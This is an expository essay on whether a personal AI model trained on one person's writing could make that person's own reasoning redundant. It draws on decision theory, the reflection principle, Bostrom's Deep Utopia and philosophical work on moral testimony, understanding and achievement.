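# Whether an AI trained on a person's thinking could make that person's own reasoning redundant

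## What it means for a model to reach a person's conclusions first

A personal model is a language model that answers questions as one particular person would. Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. To make a personal model, someone trains an existing model further on the person's essays, messages and notes, or includes those writings when asking it a question. Anyone with access can then ask it something the person has never considered. If it gives in a few seconds the same answer the person would have reached after two weeks of reading, it is not obvious why the person should do the reading. Whether they should depends partly on how well such models work, which is an empirical question, and partly on what people reason for, which is mostly not an empirical question.

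In July 2025 an essayist described questioning an existing model that his friends had fine-tuned, or trained further, on his public essays. He asked it how best to construct a society, a subject he had never published on. He thought the answer was the one his own research would have led to, and he had to look up a few of its more obscure terms. It felt to him like talking to a future version of himself who had already done the research.

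This is one man's untested impression. His account includes no answer of his own, written beforehand, to compare with the model's. Someone who reads a fluent and congenial answer can easily feel that they would have reached it too, whether or not they would have. The obscure terms could count for or against his impression. If he had never used them, they came from the general text used to train the underlying model, and the same model might have produced them without his essays. A fairer trial would have had him write his own answer first, then compare it with unlabeled answers from the fine-tuned model and the ordinary one.

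He was alarmed by the risk of manipulation and by the question of who controls the data, but he did not conclude that his thinking had become pointless. A company that holds someone's messages, notes and meeting transcripts could work out where that person's thinking is heading before they do, and use that to steer them. This worry is reasonable, but it is separate from the question of redundancy. It would remain even if the model were only roughly right, and keeping the model on its owner's laptop would remove most of it without changing whether the model makes the owner's reasoning redundant.

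Two earlier accounts are less flattering to the technology. In *JohanGPT* (2024) a PhD student named Johan describes training a model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on two years of a journal in which he had written several hundred words nearly every day. He split the journal by paragraph and labelled one paragraph as the user's message and the next as the assistant's reply, so that the model learned to carry on an entry he had begun. What came back was mainly his voice. When he asked about "vibe shifts", a recurrent theme of the journal, he found nothing to disagree with in the reply, but he admitted that it could all have been generic knowledge. When he asked whether the model could imitate him, the output was that it might, but that this would be "a dull imitation". (It would be a mistake to take the line as a self-assessment. Johan had trained the model to continue a diary, and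 diaries are full of self-deprecation.)

His suspicion about generic answers deserves more weight than he gave it, because a model can score well on average by guessing what most people would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this with personality questionnaires.

Kyle Chayka ran into a different problem in 2023, when he wrote for *The New Yorker* about a model trained on his own work. A short notice of his article, *If writing is thinking, ordering one's ideas, generating text with A.I*, quotes the passage. However often Chayka asked "Robot Kyle" to describe how he felt about being replaced, the text ended with the thought that having an AI self would make him happier. Getting the same answer every time shows that a model is consistent, but not that the answer is the person's own. Chayka took the episode as a reminder that writers fall into lazy patterns and have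 to work to avoid them. If he is right, this is a difficulty for the whole idea, because a model fitted to someone's past prose will learn the patterns but not the effort that might break them next time, since that effort isn't in the prose.

The age of the models probably explains some of the difference between these accounts and the essayist's, and temperament may explain some of it too. None of the three men counted how often the model was right.

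### How people build personal models

The three common ways to build a model of a person all start with a general model that a company has already trained on a vast amount of other people's writing. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists all three, and notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have memory features that carry information about a user from one session to the next. As a result, many people have a limited model of themselves without setting out to build one.

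Fine-tuning changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next word is. The developer cuts the person's writing into short examples, runs the model over them, and adjusts the weights so that the words the person wrote become more probable. Developers often leave the original weights alone and train only a small added module for each user. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) describes this family of methods. After training, the model can run without the person's documents because what it learned from them is stored in the weights or the added module.

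Fine-tuning a model on one person's writing has become very cheap. *I fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on my blog* describes how Nottingham did it in November 2025 with an openly available model from Meta. She had 35 posts at the time, and the project's page, *Lydia's Blog Finetuning Project*, lists 114 training examples and a cost of $0.13. The page also reports a final loss of 0.2336, which it describes as excellent. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. If the figure is the usual one (the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each actual next token), the model gave the right token a probability of about 79%, since e^(−0.2336) ≈ 0.79. Nobody's prose is that predictable to a reader who hasn't seen it before, so the model had probably memorised part of the posts. It could still be good at predicting her opinions on other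 subjects, but the low loss is not evidence that it is.

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. The person's documents are kept in a searchable store. When a question comes in, software finds the few passages that best match it and gives them to the model, which reads them and writes an answer. Keeping the system up to date only requires adding new notes to the store. The search is the weak point, because if the person has never written about a subject, no passage directly answers a question on it. The software then returns the closest matches, which may not be what the person would have drawn on.

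The simplest way to give a model a person's writing is to paste all the documents into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. Windows now hold millions of tokens, enough for several books, but Gwern (2026) argues in *Guardian Angels* that this is still far too little for everything relevant in a life. He also reports that putting 100,000 tokens of his own writing into a chatbot's prompt does not make it write like him. His explanation is that the examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate something it already learned in its original training, so it will misrepresent a person who is unlike anyone in that training, however many examples it gets. He concedes, though, that ordinary fine-tuning on a document often works worse than putting the same document in the prompt, because the model tends to memorise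 the passage without connecting it to anything else. If both points are right, no method is best in every case.

*Making of IAN v2* (Kirchner, 2025) describes three attempts by one person to build an AI version of himself. In 2021, Kirchner fine-tuned a model on about a decade of his own text. It took 20 seconds to produce a paragraph of some 200 tokens, which by his own account did not make much sense, and it became too expensive to run when a research grant ended. He then tried retrieval, without success. His 2025 version uses no training. He runs Claude, Anthropic's model, inside the folder that holds his notes, with standing instructions to act as "IAN v2" and tools to search and edit the files. He prefers it to the original in every way that matters to him. Accounts like this rarely include numbers, but he reports accepting more than 95% of the changes the system proposes to his notes.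 Those changes bring a summary into line with journal entries he has already written, so the figure is some evidence that the system keeps his records well, but very little evidence that it could anticipate him.

Some projects supplement the other routes by personalizing the objective, the goal toward which training pushes the model. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods by whether the personal material enters through the input, the model or the objective. To personalize the objective, the developer might show the person pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred ones. Nottingham planned to do this with her own reactions to her model's output. This is probably the most promising addition for matching a person's conclusions, because it corrects what the model gets wrong about the person instead of only adding more of what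 they have already written.

### What the answer might be

Ask a personal model what its owner thinks about inheritance tax, and the reply could be any of three things.

If the person has published an article on inheritance tax, the model's reply can restate it, and anyone can check the restatement against the article. Restating it saves time but doesn't make the person's reasoning redundant, because the person did that reasoning before the model existed.

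If the owner has written about property, family and fairness but never about inheritance tax, the model has to extrapolate. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) tests a well-defined version of this task. The model receives a list of statements describing one person's attitudes, such as that they somewhat trust people they meet for the first time and disagree that work is a duty towards society. It then has to pick the statement this person would most likely agree with from each of several groups of new statements. Researchers can score the choices because the person has already answered.

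Extrapolation can mean predicting views a person holds but has not written down, or views they have not yet formed. Nottingham reports that her model did the first, and she thought it could also give roughly her thoughts on topics she had never considered. A person can immediately judge whether the model has described a view they already hold. If they have not yet formed a view, they read the model's version before forming their own, and it may influence them. Nottingham seems to have seen the difference, because she listed predicting her takes on things she had not yet encountered among the tests she still had to run. One way around the problem is to test predictions that the person never sees. *Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user* suggests holding back a recording of someone browsing ten tweets and testing whether the model can predict what they did. This would be a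 real test, but predicting how someone browses tweets is very different from predicting their conclusions on a subject such as inheritance tax.

The remaining possibility is that the model estimates the owner's considered view, meaning the conclusion they would reach after thinking the question through with more time and better information. This can differ from a correct extrapolation. A woman might at first oppose inheritance tax but come to support it after a week with the evidence. A model that outputs "against" would correctly predict her first reaction but not her considered view. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews research in psychology and behavioural economics showing that such gaps are systematic, because quick judgments rely on whatever stands out, such as how fluent a text is, while later ones draw on information that was not available at the start.

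Researchers were trying to predict considered judgments years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked volunteers to give the probability that a statement was true, then revise it as they got more time. For estimation puzzles, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles, people had 15 seconds, then a further 60, then a further 180. For claims by American politicians, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could search the web. Quick answers are easier to collect, so the team thought a program might learn to predict slow answers from many quick ones and a few slow ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people but found the result disappointing. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the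 team had expected, and they could hardly distinguish differences between individuals from noise. The design is still good, but its main limitation here is that "slow" meant eight minutes at most, whereas the essayist was talking about a piece of research he had yet to do.

The essayist claimed in July 2025 to have an estimate of his considered view, and the threat of redundancy depends on that claim. The natural measure is a match rate, the share of questions on which the model's extrapolation agrees with the view the person reaches after thinking. But a general model has read far more than its owner ever will, so it may estimate what the owner would think given facts the owner would never have found. That conclusion could be better than the owner's own, but it is harder to say that the owner was about to reach it.

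### Three senses of "redundant"

The word "redundant" also needs some care, because a person's reasoning could become redundant in one sense and not in the others.

A person's own reasoning could be unnecessary for reaching a conclusion if the model gives the answer they would have reached and they have good grounds for believing that it does. Without those grounds, even a model that is always right saves them no work, because they would have to think the question through to check its answer.

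A person's reasoning could be unnecessary to other people. An editor who wants a columnist's opinion, or a firm that wants a consultant's, might ask the model instead. Gwern has this in mind when he warns that a system that fails to amplify its owner makes it easier for a third party to replace the owner with an AI. Other people may need much less accuracy than the person herself would. The editor might be content with a model that predicts the columnist's opinion correctly four times in five, if it is cheap and never misses a deadline, but the columnist would be foolish to adopt its answers as her own at that accuracy. If she keeps a very accurate model to herself, nothing changes for her editor.

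The reasoning could also lose its point for the person who does it. This seems closer to what people fear when they find the idea depressing, and it does not follow from the other two senses. A crossword is no less worth doing because the solution is printed on the next page. But someone who reasons only to find out what to do might see no reason to continue once the answer was available. Gwern observes that handing writing over to a machine destroys most of its non-financial point for writers, because they write to express themselves and to make something. Much of the disagreement is about whether private reasoning is like writing in this respect, or like long division, which hardly anyone missed when calculators arrived.

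People hold roughly four views on this question. Some hold that once a model forecasts a person's considered views reliably enough, working them out again is wasted effort. Others reply that the conclusion matters less than the understanding, skill and view of one's own that come only from doing the thinking. A third group objects that even a perfect forecast is just a fact about oneself, and cannot replace weighing the reasons and making up one's mind. Others, including Gwern, think a good personal model would extend its owner's reasoning and free them to work on the questions it cannot answer.

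## The argument that reasoning becomes redundant

The argument that a personal model makes its owner's reasoning redundant has two premises. The first is that people reason in order to reach good conclusions, and the second is that a reliable extrapolation of their thinking supplies those conclusions without the effort. If both premises are true, an owner who still spends two weeks on a question is doing unnecessary work.

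Much ordinary behaviour fits the first premise. People usually stop thinking about a question once they have settled it, and they rely on conclusions after forgetting the reasons for them. A man who studied pension funds ten years ago may remember only which fund he chose, and it would be odd to insist that he repeat the study before making his next monthly contribution. A defender of the argument can ask why he may rely on that old conclusion but not on one the AI predicts he would reach next month. One difference is that the old study actually took place, but perhaps that matters only because it gives him a reason to trust the result. If so, a long record of accurate predictions of his conclusions would give him a reason too.

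A personal model also avoids a familiar objection to letting experts decide. An economist can tell a voter what an inheritance tax would do, but whether to support it depends partly on what the voter cares about, and the economist may care about something else. If the model is accurate, its answer reflects the voter's own priorities. So the argument applies to moral and political questions, which people are usually least willing to hand over.

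Even so, the argument is missing a step between its premises and its conclusion. A forecast that a voter will come to support the tax is a fact about the voter, and it is not obvious why that should give her a reason to support it now. The best attempt to supply that step comes from probability theory.

### From a forecast to a belief

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed what he called the reflection principle, in a paper titled "Belief and the Will". It concerns credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Write P0 for a person's credences now and P1 for her credences at some later time. The principle is then

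P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r

Supposing that she will later believe A to degree r, she should believe A to degree r now. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she might later have, weighted by how likely she is to have each one.

Suppose a shop owner wonders whether a second shop would pay for itself within three years. She has a personal model whose record she trusts. It predicts a 70% chance that two weeks of work on the question will leave her with a credence of 0.9 that the shop would pay for itself, and a 30% chance that the work will leave her with a credence of 0.2. Her credence now should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. That figure is provisional, because the work will move her to either 0.9 or 0.2. If the model had instead predicted that she was practically certain to end at 0.9, she should move to 0.9 at once, and the two weeks of work would then not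 change her credence.

Van Fraassen originally defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose the shopkeeper breaks the principle by having a credence of 0.5 that the second shop will succeed, conditional on her credence ending at 0.2. She will pay 50p for a bet that returns £1 if the shop succeeds, with her 50p refunded unless her credence does end at 0.2. If it does, she will think the bet worth only 20p and sell it back for that, losing 30p whether or not the shop succeeds. To make her lose in the other case too, the bookmaker charges her 3p for a side bet that pays 10p if she ends at 0.2, which she considers fair because she gives that a 30% chance. She now loses 23p if she ends at 0.2 and 3p if she does not.

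Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the Dutch book argument fails because it depends on doubtful assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, a person can violate Reflection and face no sure loss, provided her credences obey the laws of probability and she revises them by conditionalization, which means that when she learns something, she adopts the credences she previously had on the supposition that it was true. When van Fraassen (1995) returned to the subject, he generalised the principle and argued for it without using Dutch books.

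He was also answering critics who had found cases in which following the principle would be foolish. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it tomorrow knows he will then be nearly certain he can fly, but that gives him no reason to believe it today. William Talbott described a man who is sure he ate spaghetti for dinner, but knows that in a year he will have forgotten the meal and will judge only by how often he eats spaghetti. His low confidence next year shouldn't make him doubt tonight what he ate. In both cases the person foresees a later self who is worse placed to judge than he is now.

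Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proposed a condition that covers both cases. Under Briggs's Qualified Reflection, a person should obey the principle only if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. The man on the drug will not conditionalize properly, and the man who forgets will lose evidence he once had. Briggs also distinguished incoherence from self-doubt. *Diachronic Dutch Books* explains that a person who suspects she will one day reason badly may be coherent today, in which case she need not take her future opinion as her guide.

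Almost nobody can be certain that they will update correctly on only true evidence for two weeks, so strictly speaking the qualified principle hardly ever applies. The redundancy argument survives this, because the shopkeeper can be fairly confident in her later self and treat the forecast as strong evidence, discounted for the mistakes she expects to make. But she has to ask exactly what the model forecasts. A model fitted to a person's past writing may predict the conclusions he will actually reach, including those he reaches when he is tired or flattered. If he has a habit of talking himself into whatever he wanted in the first place, an accurate model will predict that he will do it again, and that prediction gives him no reason to adopt the conclusion early.

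### What thinking is worth when it is free

The shopkeeper's forecast of 70% and 30% gives her a sensible credence, but she still does not know which way the two weeks would go. With a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, she can calculate what finding out would be worth to her.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem behind it to several earlier writers. One of them was A. J. Ayer, who in 1957 considered a bet on a horse. One probability that the horse will win takes account only of the fact that a champion jockey is riding it, and another takes account of many other facts as well. Some philosophers then regarded probability as a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On their view each figure was correct relative to its own evidence, so they owed an explanation of why everyone would rather bet on the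 second. Good's explanation was practical. If a person can make an observation at no cost before choosing what to do, the expected value of looking first is never lower than that of choosing straight away. It is higher if some possible result would change her choice. (Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.)

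The proof rests on an inequality. Let f(j, k) be the value of act j if the observation has result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. A person who looks first can choose the best act for each result, so she can expect the sum over k of the maximum over j of f(j, k). A person who does not look must choose one act to cover every result, so she can expect at most the maximum over j of the sum over k of f(j, k). The first quantity cannot be smaller than the second, because a person who has looked can still choose the act she would have chosen without looking.

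Suppose a second shop would earn the shopkeeper 100 if it succeeds and lose her 100 if it fails, while doing nothing is worth 0. With a credence of 0.69 that it will succeed, she expects 69 − 31 = 38 from opening it, so she would open it. If she does the two weeks' work first, there is a 70% chance that her credence ends at 0.9 and she opens the shop, expecting 80, and a 30% chance that it ends at 0.2 and she doesn't open it. Her expected gain if she does the work is therefore 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56, which makes the work worth 18 to her before subtracting what it costs.

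The 18 comes entirely from the chance that she would change her decision. If the two possible end points had been 0.9 and 0.6, she would have opened the shop either way, and the work would have been worth nothing to the decision even though the forecast was uncertain. The same would be true if the model had forecast 0.9 with certainty.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher of science Brian Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions. One is that making the observation must not spoil whatever the person is choosing about. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Asking a personal model could have a similar effect if reading the answer changed the conclusion its owner would otherwise have reached. The person must also expect to handle the result sensibly. A prisoner would not meet this condition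 if he believed that his captor was about to put a worm in his brain that would make him believe the opposite of whatever he observed. Neither would a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then chooses the worst option.

A further difficulty is that much of the thinking a personal model might replace involves no observation. Good's theorem applies directly if the shopkeeper spends a fortnight visiting competitors and reading leases. But if she only goes over facts she already has, she acquires no evidence and, according to the standard theory, gains nothing. That theory describes an ideally rational agent who, unlike real people, already sees everything that follows from what she knows. Someone asked whether 1,001 is prime might put the chance at one half, then notice after a minute that it is 7 × 11 × 13. An ideal agent would have put the chance at zero from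 the beginning.

Good took up this case in later work, where he used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes because someone has thought or calculated further, with no new observation. He also held that a person who has to do her own calculating should maximise expected value after allowing for the time and effort it takes. He called this type II rationality. By this standard it can be rational to stop early, settle for a rough answer, or presumably ask a machine.

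Skyrms shows that the original theorem needs few assumptions to cover pure thought. The change of belief can have any cause, even a sudden insight. The person need only regard the coming change as a learning experience, which Skyrms defines using a form of the reflection principle. Supposing that she will end up with certain credences, she must be willing to adopt them now. Her expected gain from the best available act, plotted against her credence, never bends downwards, so its average over the credences she might end up with is at least as high as its value at the average of those credences. The shopkeeper's 56 and 38 are an example.

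Skyrms's result is a problem for a simple version of the redundancy argument. The argument relies on the reflection principle to justify the shopkeeper in adopting the forecast's conclusion. But if that principle holds for her, thinking that is free can't be expected to leave her worse off, and it is worth doing whenever it might change what she does. A defender of the argument therefore has to say either that the forecast is nearly certain or that the thinking costs more than it is worth. The shopkeeper should think it through herself if doing so costs 10, but rely on the forecast and open the shop if it costs 25.

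### How accurate the model would have to be

Often an AI model gives a plain answer instead of probabilities, and its owner knows only how often its answers have been right. A simple model of that choice, devised for this reference and not taken from the literature, shows how accurate she would need the AI to be.

Let V be the worth of holding her considered view. Let c be the cost of the thinking and b the process value, which is whatever she gains from reasoning apart from the conclusion. Let q be the match rate. Assume for now that an answer that does not match her considered view is worth nothing. If she thinks for herself she gets V − c + b. If she relies on the model she can expect qV. Relying on the model is better when qV is greater than V − c + b, or in other words when

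q > 1 − (c − b)/V

Suppose that the effort of thinking counts as a loss of 10 and that thinking has no process value. If her considered view is worth 100, the model has to match it more than 90% of the time. If the view is worth 1,000, the model has to match it more than 99% of the time, because each mismatch loses ten times as much while the effort saved is the same. The threshold therefore depends on the ratio of effort to stakes, so a question worth 1,000 that would take 100 in effort has a threshold of 90% again. A person would do best to hand over questions that take a lot of work and do not matter much, such as which of forty similar insurance policies to buy.

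Process value raises the threshold quickly: with V at 100 and c at 10, a process value b of 6 moves the threshold from 90% to 96%. Once b is as large as c, no accuracy is enough, because even a perfect model would leave her no better off than reasoning for herself. The two sides can therefore agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about whether to use it, because someone who puts b near zero will think the decision depends entirely on q, while someone who puts b above c will give q little weight.

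If a mismatch also does harm worth L, the threshold becomes 1 − (c − b)/(V + L), because the harm adds to the stakes. A decision worth 100 if she gets it right, with a loss of 900 if she gets it wrong, has the same 99% threshold as a decision worth 1,000 with no such loss.

The formula's most important omission is that her considered view may itself be mistaken. It counts every departure from that view as a failure, but if she would have been wrong, a model that disagrees with her may be right. Suppose a question has a yes or no answer, the correct answer is worth 100, and she would get such questions right 80% of the time after thinking. Suppose too that the model matches her equally often whether she would be right or wrong. With c at 10 and b at 0, the threshold falls from 90% to about 83%, because one mismatch in five corrects an error of hers. A person who overrates her own judgment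 will therefore demand more fidelity from a model than is good for her.

If the model were right more often than the person it was trained on, its most useful answers would be the ones that differed from hers, and she should stop caring whether it matches her. She would then be taking advice from a better-informed source, and a general model that had never seen her writing might do as well on any question that does not depend on her values. That would be an argument for using AI in general, and it predates models trained on one person's writing.

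### Shallow and deep redundancy

People often say that they enjoy thinking and learn from it, so setting b near zero may seem exaggerated. The strongest reason to take a low figure seriously comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has considered what would happen if machines could supply those benefits too. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which superintelligent AI has gone well and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

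Hammerton (2024) reviews Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, which describes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem, which a society could address by developing a culture of leisure and educating people for hobbies, conversation, sport and the arts. Deep redundancy is harder to live with because it would extend to leisure too. People would no longer need to exercise if tiny machines could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if AI could edit their brains to add knowledge and skills.

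Exercise and learning are good examples because people often say they would do them for their own sake if they had the time. Someone who would give up running if a machine kept her fit overnight wanted fitness more than running, and someone who would stop studying Italian if she could have it installed wanted to know the language. Not everyone would stop, but some people very likely would, and people are probably poor judges of which group they belong to. In the formula, part of what a person counts as process value may be a further product that she could get more easily elsewhere.

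Existing personal models do not come close to this. They can give their owner a conclusion, but they can't put the understanding behind it into her head, so much of b remains. Bostrom considers the gap large. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he says that installing knowledge directly would mean reading the brain's existing connections, working out what they encode, and changing millions or even trillions of them without damaging what was already there. He thinks this is a task for a mature superintelligence, and that until then reading, thinking and talking remain the best ways for people to change what is in their own minds.

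In the same conversation, Bostrom gives a more practical form of the redundancy argument. He says that since his late teens he has thought of philosophy as having a deadline, after which AI or cognitively enhanced people would do it far better. He therefore chose to work on questions where it might matter to have an answer now instead of in a few hundred years. This is a reason to change the order in which one thinks about questions rather than to stop thinking about them. It also applies to personal decisions, since working today on one that can wait for a better model is harder to justify than working on one that is due on Friday. Bostrom also suggests that people with very long lives might want to ration their discoveries by saving some questions for later.

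Bostrom is more hopeful about the solved world than the word "redundancy" suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* lists the values he thinks would survive there, from the least demanding to the most. People could still feel pleasure, appreciate art and scientific truths that others had discovered, play games and climb mountains. Climbers don't regard the summit of Everest as pointless just because they could hire a helicopter to the top. For people who want to make a difference, he suggests religious ritual and duties to the dead, because a robot cannot fast on someone's behalf, and perhaps only a granddaughter can honour her grandmother's wish to be remembered by her descendants. In the interview with Bi he adds existing relationships, such as a parent's with a child, where a more capable substitute would still be a different person.

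Bostrom also considers whether such lives would have meaning. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that they would lack something on the theory of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must produce value in the world. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom never defends it against rival theories or says how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

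If reasoning is like climbing Everest, the people who value it will keep doing it even when there is an easier way. But the Astral Codex Ten review raises a doubt about Bostrom's games that is directly relevant to personal models, because it concerns prediction. The review describes a computer that could always predict exactly, from a weightlifter's genes and training plan, how much he would be able to lift in one year and in two. It suggests that weightlifting would then hardly be a sport, since much of its interest lies in not knowing who has a hidden talent. The lifter would still have to do all the lifting, but the result could no longer be a surprise. The review allows that baseball might survive, because gusts of wind would limit the computer to giving each team a probability of winning, which bookmakers already do.

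## The argument that the value lies in the thinking itself

Unlike the weightlifter, a voter who asks a personal model what she will conclude about inheritance tax can skip the work, and many people feel that she would miss something if she did. In the formula above, whatever she misses belongs in b, the process value. People who think b is large often give several reasons together: she would not understand her own view, she would not have achieved anything, and the view would not really be hers. These are different losses, and a model might cause one without the others.

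To separate the value of thinking from the value of reaching the right answer, it helps to suppose that the model always gives the answer the voter would reach after careful thought, that this answer is always correct, and that she knows both of these things. No such model exists, but the supposition sets aside objections about accuracy. O'Sullivan argues in *Writing is thinking* that a hunch is compatible with thousands of statements, many of which contradict each other, and that a writer who has a language model flesh it out cannot tell whether she would have arrived at the version she gets. That is a good reason to distrust current models, but it doesn't apply to the supposed one. If thinking has a value of its own, some of that value must remain when accuracy is no longer in doubt.

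### Understanding

Philosophers have worked out the case for understanding most fully in a debate about moral testimony, which means taking someone else's word for what is right or wrong. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills argues that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Someone can know that plagiarism is wrong, and even know that it is wrong because it is a form of stealing, simply because a reliable friend told her both things. To understand why it is wrong she has to grasp the connection, and Hills treats grasping as a set of abilities. If p is the moral claim and q is the reason for it, a person who understands why p can, in the right circumstances:

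- follow someone else's explanation of why p
- explain why p in her own words
- conclude that p, or that probably p, from the information that q
- conclude that p′ from the information that q′, where these are similar to p and q but not the same
- give the right explanation, q, when she has only the information that p
- give the right explanation, q′, when she has only the information that p′

Suppose a teacher asks her model whether she may show the class a pupil's essay as an example of bad writing. It answers that she may not, because she would be humiliating him for other people's benefit. She believes both the answer and the reason. If she also understands the reason, then when a colleague suggests leaving the boy's name off, she can see that it still applies if the whole class knows his handwriting. She can also see that it does not apply to an essay by someone who died a century ago.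 If another colleague tells her that it is wrong to pin up exam marks beside pupils' names, she can work out why. If the head of department asks her to justify her decision, she can do so in her own words.

A teacher who has only the sentence may not know what to do once the case changes. But she can always ask again, and if the model is always right, she will treat every pupil correctly for the rest of her career. Hills therefore can't argue here that the teacher would act better if she understood the reasons herself. Her remaining objections are that the teacher may be unable to justify her conduct to the people it affects, and that she does the right thing because of the model's answer, not because of how it would affect the boy. Hills thinks this matters to a person's character. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes up Hills's metaphor, in which a virtuous person is her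 own moral compass, while someone who relies on testimony merely has access to one.

Hills concludes that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, though she allows that they probably should in some situations. David Enoch, who is much more favourable to deference, argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when everything else is equal, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. The teacher's case shows how strong this argument is. If she is 80% sure that showing the essay would be harmless, and the model could settle the matter, then by refusing to ask she accepts a one-in-five chance of humiliating a child so that she can exercise her own judgement.

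Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference, but he traces this to the emotions that go with moral judgments. A decent person is troubled by the boy's humiliation. Someone who has only been told that the act is wrong can be troubled by the fact that it is wrong, without knowing why, and that seems a cold substitute. Enoch does not think this undermines the case for deferring, because someone can be obliged to make a decision even if they have the wrong feelings about it.

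Both philosophers could be largely right. The teacher ought to ask, though it is regrettable that she has to. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell allows that a person who cannot learn a moral fact for herself without great sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer, since otherwise she is likely to do something impermissible. He adds that it would still have been better to reach the knowledge without deferring.

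It may be less of a pity than it looks, because asking does not stop her thinking afterwards. As *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out, a person who does not know a moral truth has no understanding of it to lose by accepting someone's word. If anything, she should find it easier to work out why a claim is true once she knows that it is. The teacher can put the essay back in the drawer on Monday and think about humiliation on Tuesday. This weakens the case for refusing to consult a model, but it is awkward for the redundancy argument too, since she has a reason to do the thinking even though she already has the answer. (Whether people do go back and think once they have an answer is an empirical matter.)

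The model could also give its reasons, though it could be right in every verdict and still explain its verdicts badly. *How Do I Value This Thinking?* cites research at Anthropic in which models' stated reasoning mentioned what had actually driven the answer as rarely as a quarter of the time. But what drove the answer matters little to the teacher, who needs good reasons and can check whether the model's are good.

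Following good reasons can give a person as much understanding as finding them. Nearly everyone who understands why there are infinitely many prime numbers learned the proof from someone else. But following an explanation is only one of the abilities on Hills's list, and a person can follow each step of an argument and still be lost when the facts change slightly. *How Do I Value This Thinking?* suggests closing the session and seeing whether you can rebuild the argument unaided. This is a sensible test of the ability to explain something in one's own words, but a person with a good memory could pass it without being able to handle a new case. A better test would be to have the model describe ten unfamiliar classrooms and leave the teacher to judge each one, which would require a good deal of thinking from her.

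Someone who finds the reasons herself has the advantage of knowing how close the decision was, because she has usually tried other explanations and discovered why they fail. A good tutor can teach that too, and presumably so could a good model. If there is a part of moral understanding that a model could not teach, it may be the part that comes from experience. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's abilities are too narrow to explain why first-person experience matters to moral understanding. A teacher who was once laughed at in front of a class may see something in the boy's situation that no explanation would have shown her. If Sliwa is right, two weeks of reasoning alone would not have shown it to her either.

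The value of understanding is therefore a reason to think about a conclusion but a fairly weak reason to think before seeing it. People can also lose sight of this value when they count only results. In *The Lost Subject*, Eisenstein quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom on 100- to 200-page papers that people now produce by having an AI write and check a proof, and that no human has read. Even if every theorem in them were true, nobody would know why. Eisenstein thinks that while results may change the world, understanding changes the person who has it, which is roughly what Hills holds about moral character.

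### Achievement

A model can help its owner understand a conclusion, but it cannot give her the achievement of having reached it. The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the most developed account of why in *Achievement* (2015). On her view, an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes a product. A process is difficult if it demands intense effort from the person doing it. It competently causes the product if she knows enough about how her actions bring about the result that her success isn't a fluke. The product need not be worth much in itself. Much of the value of an achievement comes from the exercise of will and reason that goes into it.

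Typing a question meets neither condition for achievement, because it takes no effort and the person who types it has little idea how the answer came about. A more accurate model wouldn't change this, so achievement passes the test of the perfect model more easily than understanding does. But if difficulty is what counts, the voter would do better to research in a language she barely reads, and nobody thinks she should. People generally admire effort when the task requires it. With a perfect model the task no longer does, so continuing to struggle when the answer is one query away looks like playing a game.

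In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen starts from Bernard Suits's idea that to play a game is to take on unnecessary obstacles voluntarily, for the sake of the activity they make possible. Nguyen then distinguishes two motives for playing. In achievement play, the player wants to win because winning is valuable to her. In striving play, she adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, which reverses the usual practice of choosing means for the sake of an end.

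In a party game such as Twister, players contort themselves to reach coloured spots on a mat. The fun comes when they fall over, but only if they were trying not to. So they have to want to stay upright while the game lasts, though they can forget about that goal immediately afterwards. Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends, and he considers the ability to take them up and put them down an ordinary and useful part of human agency.

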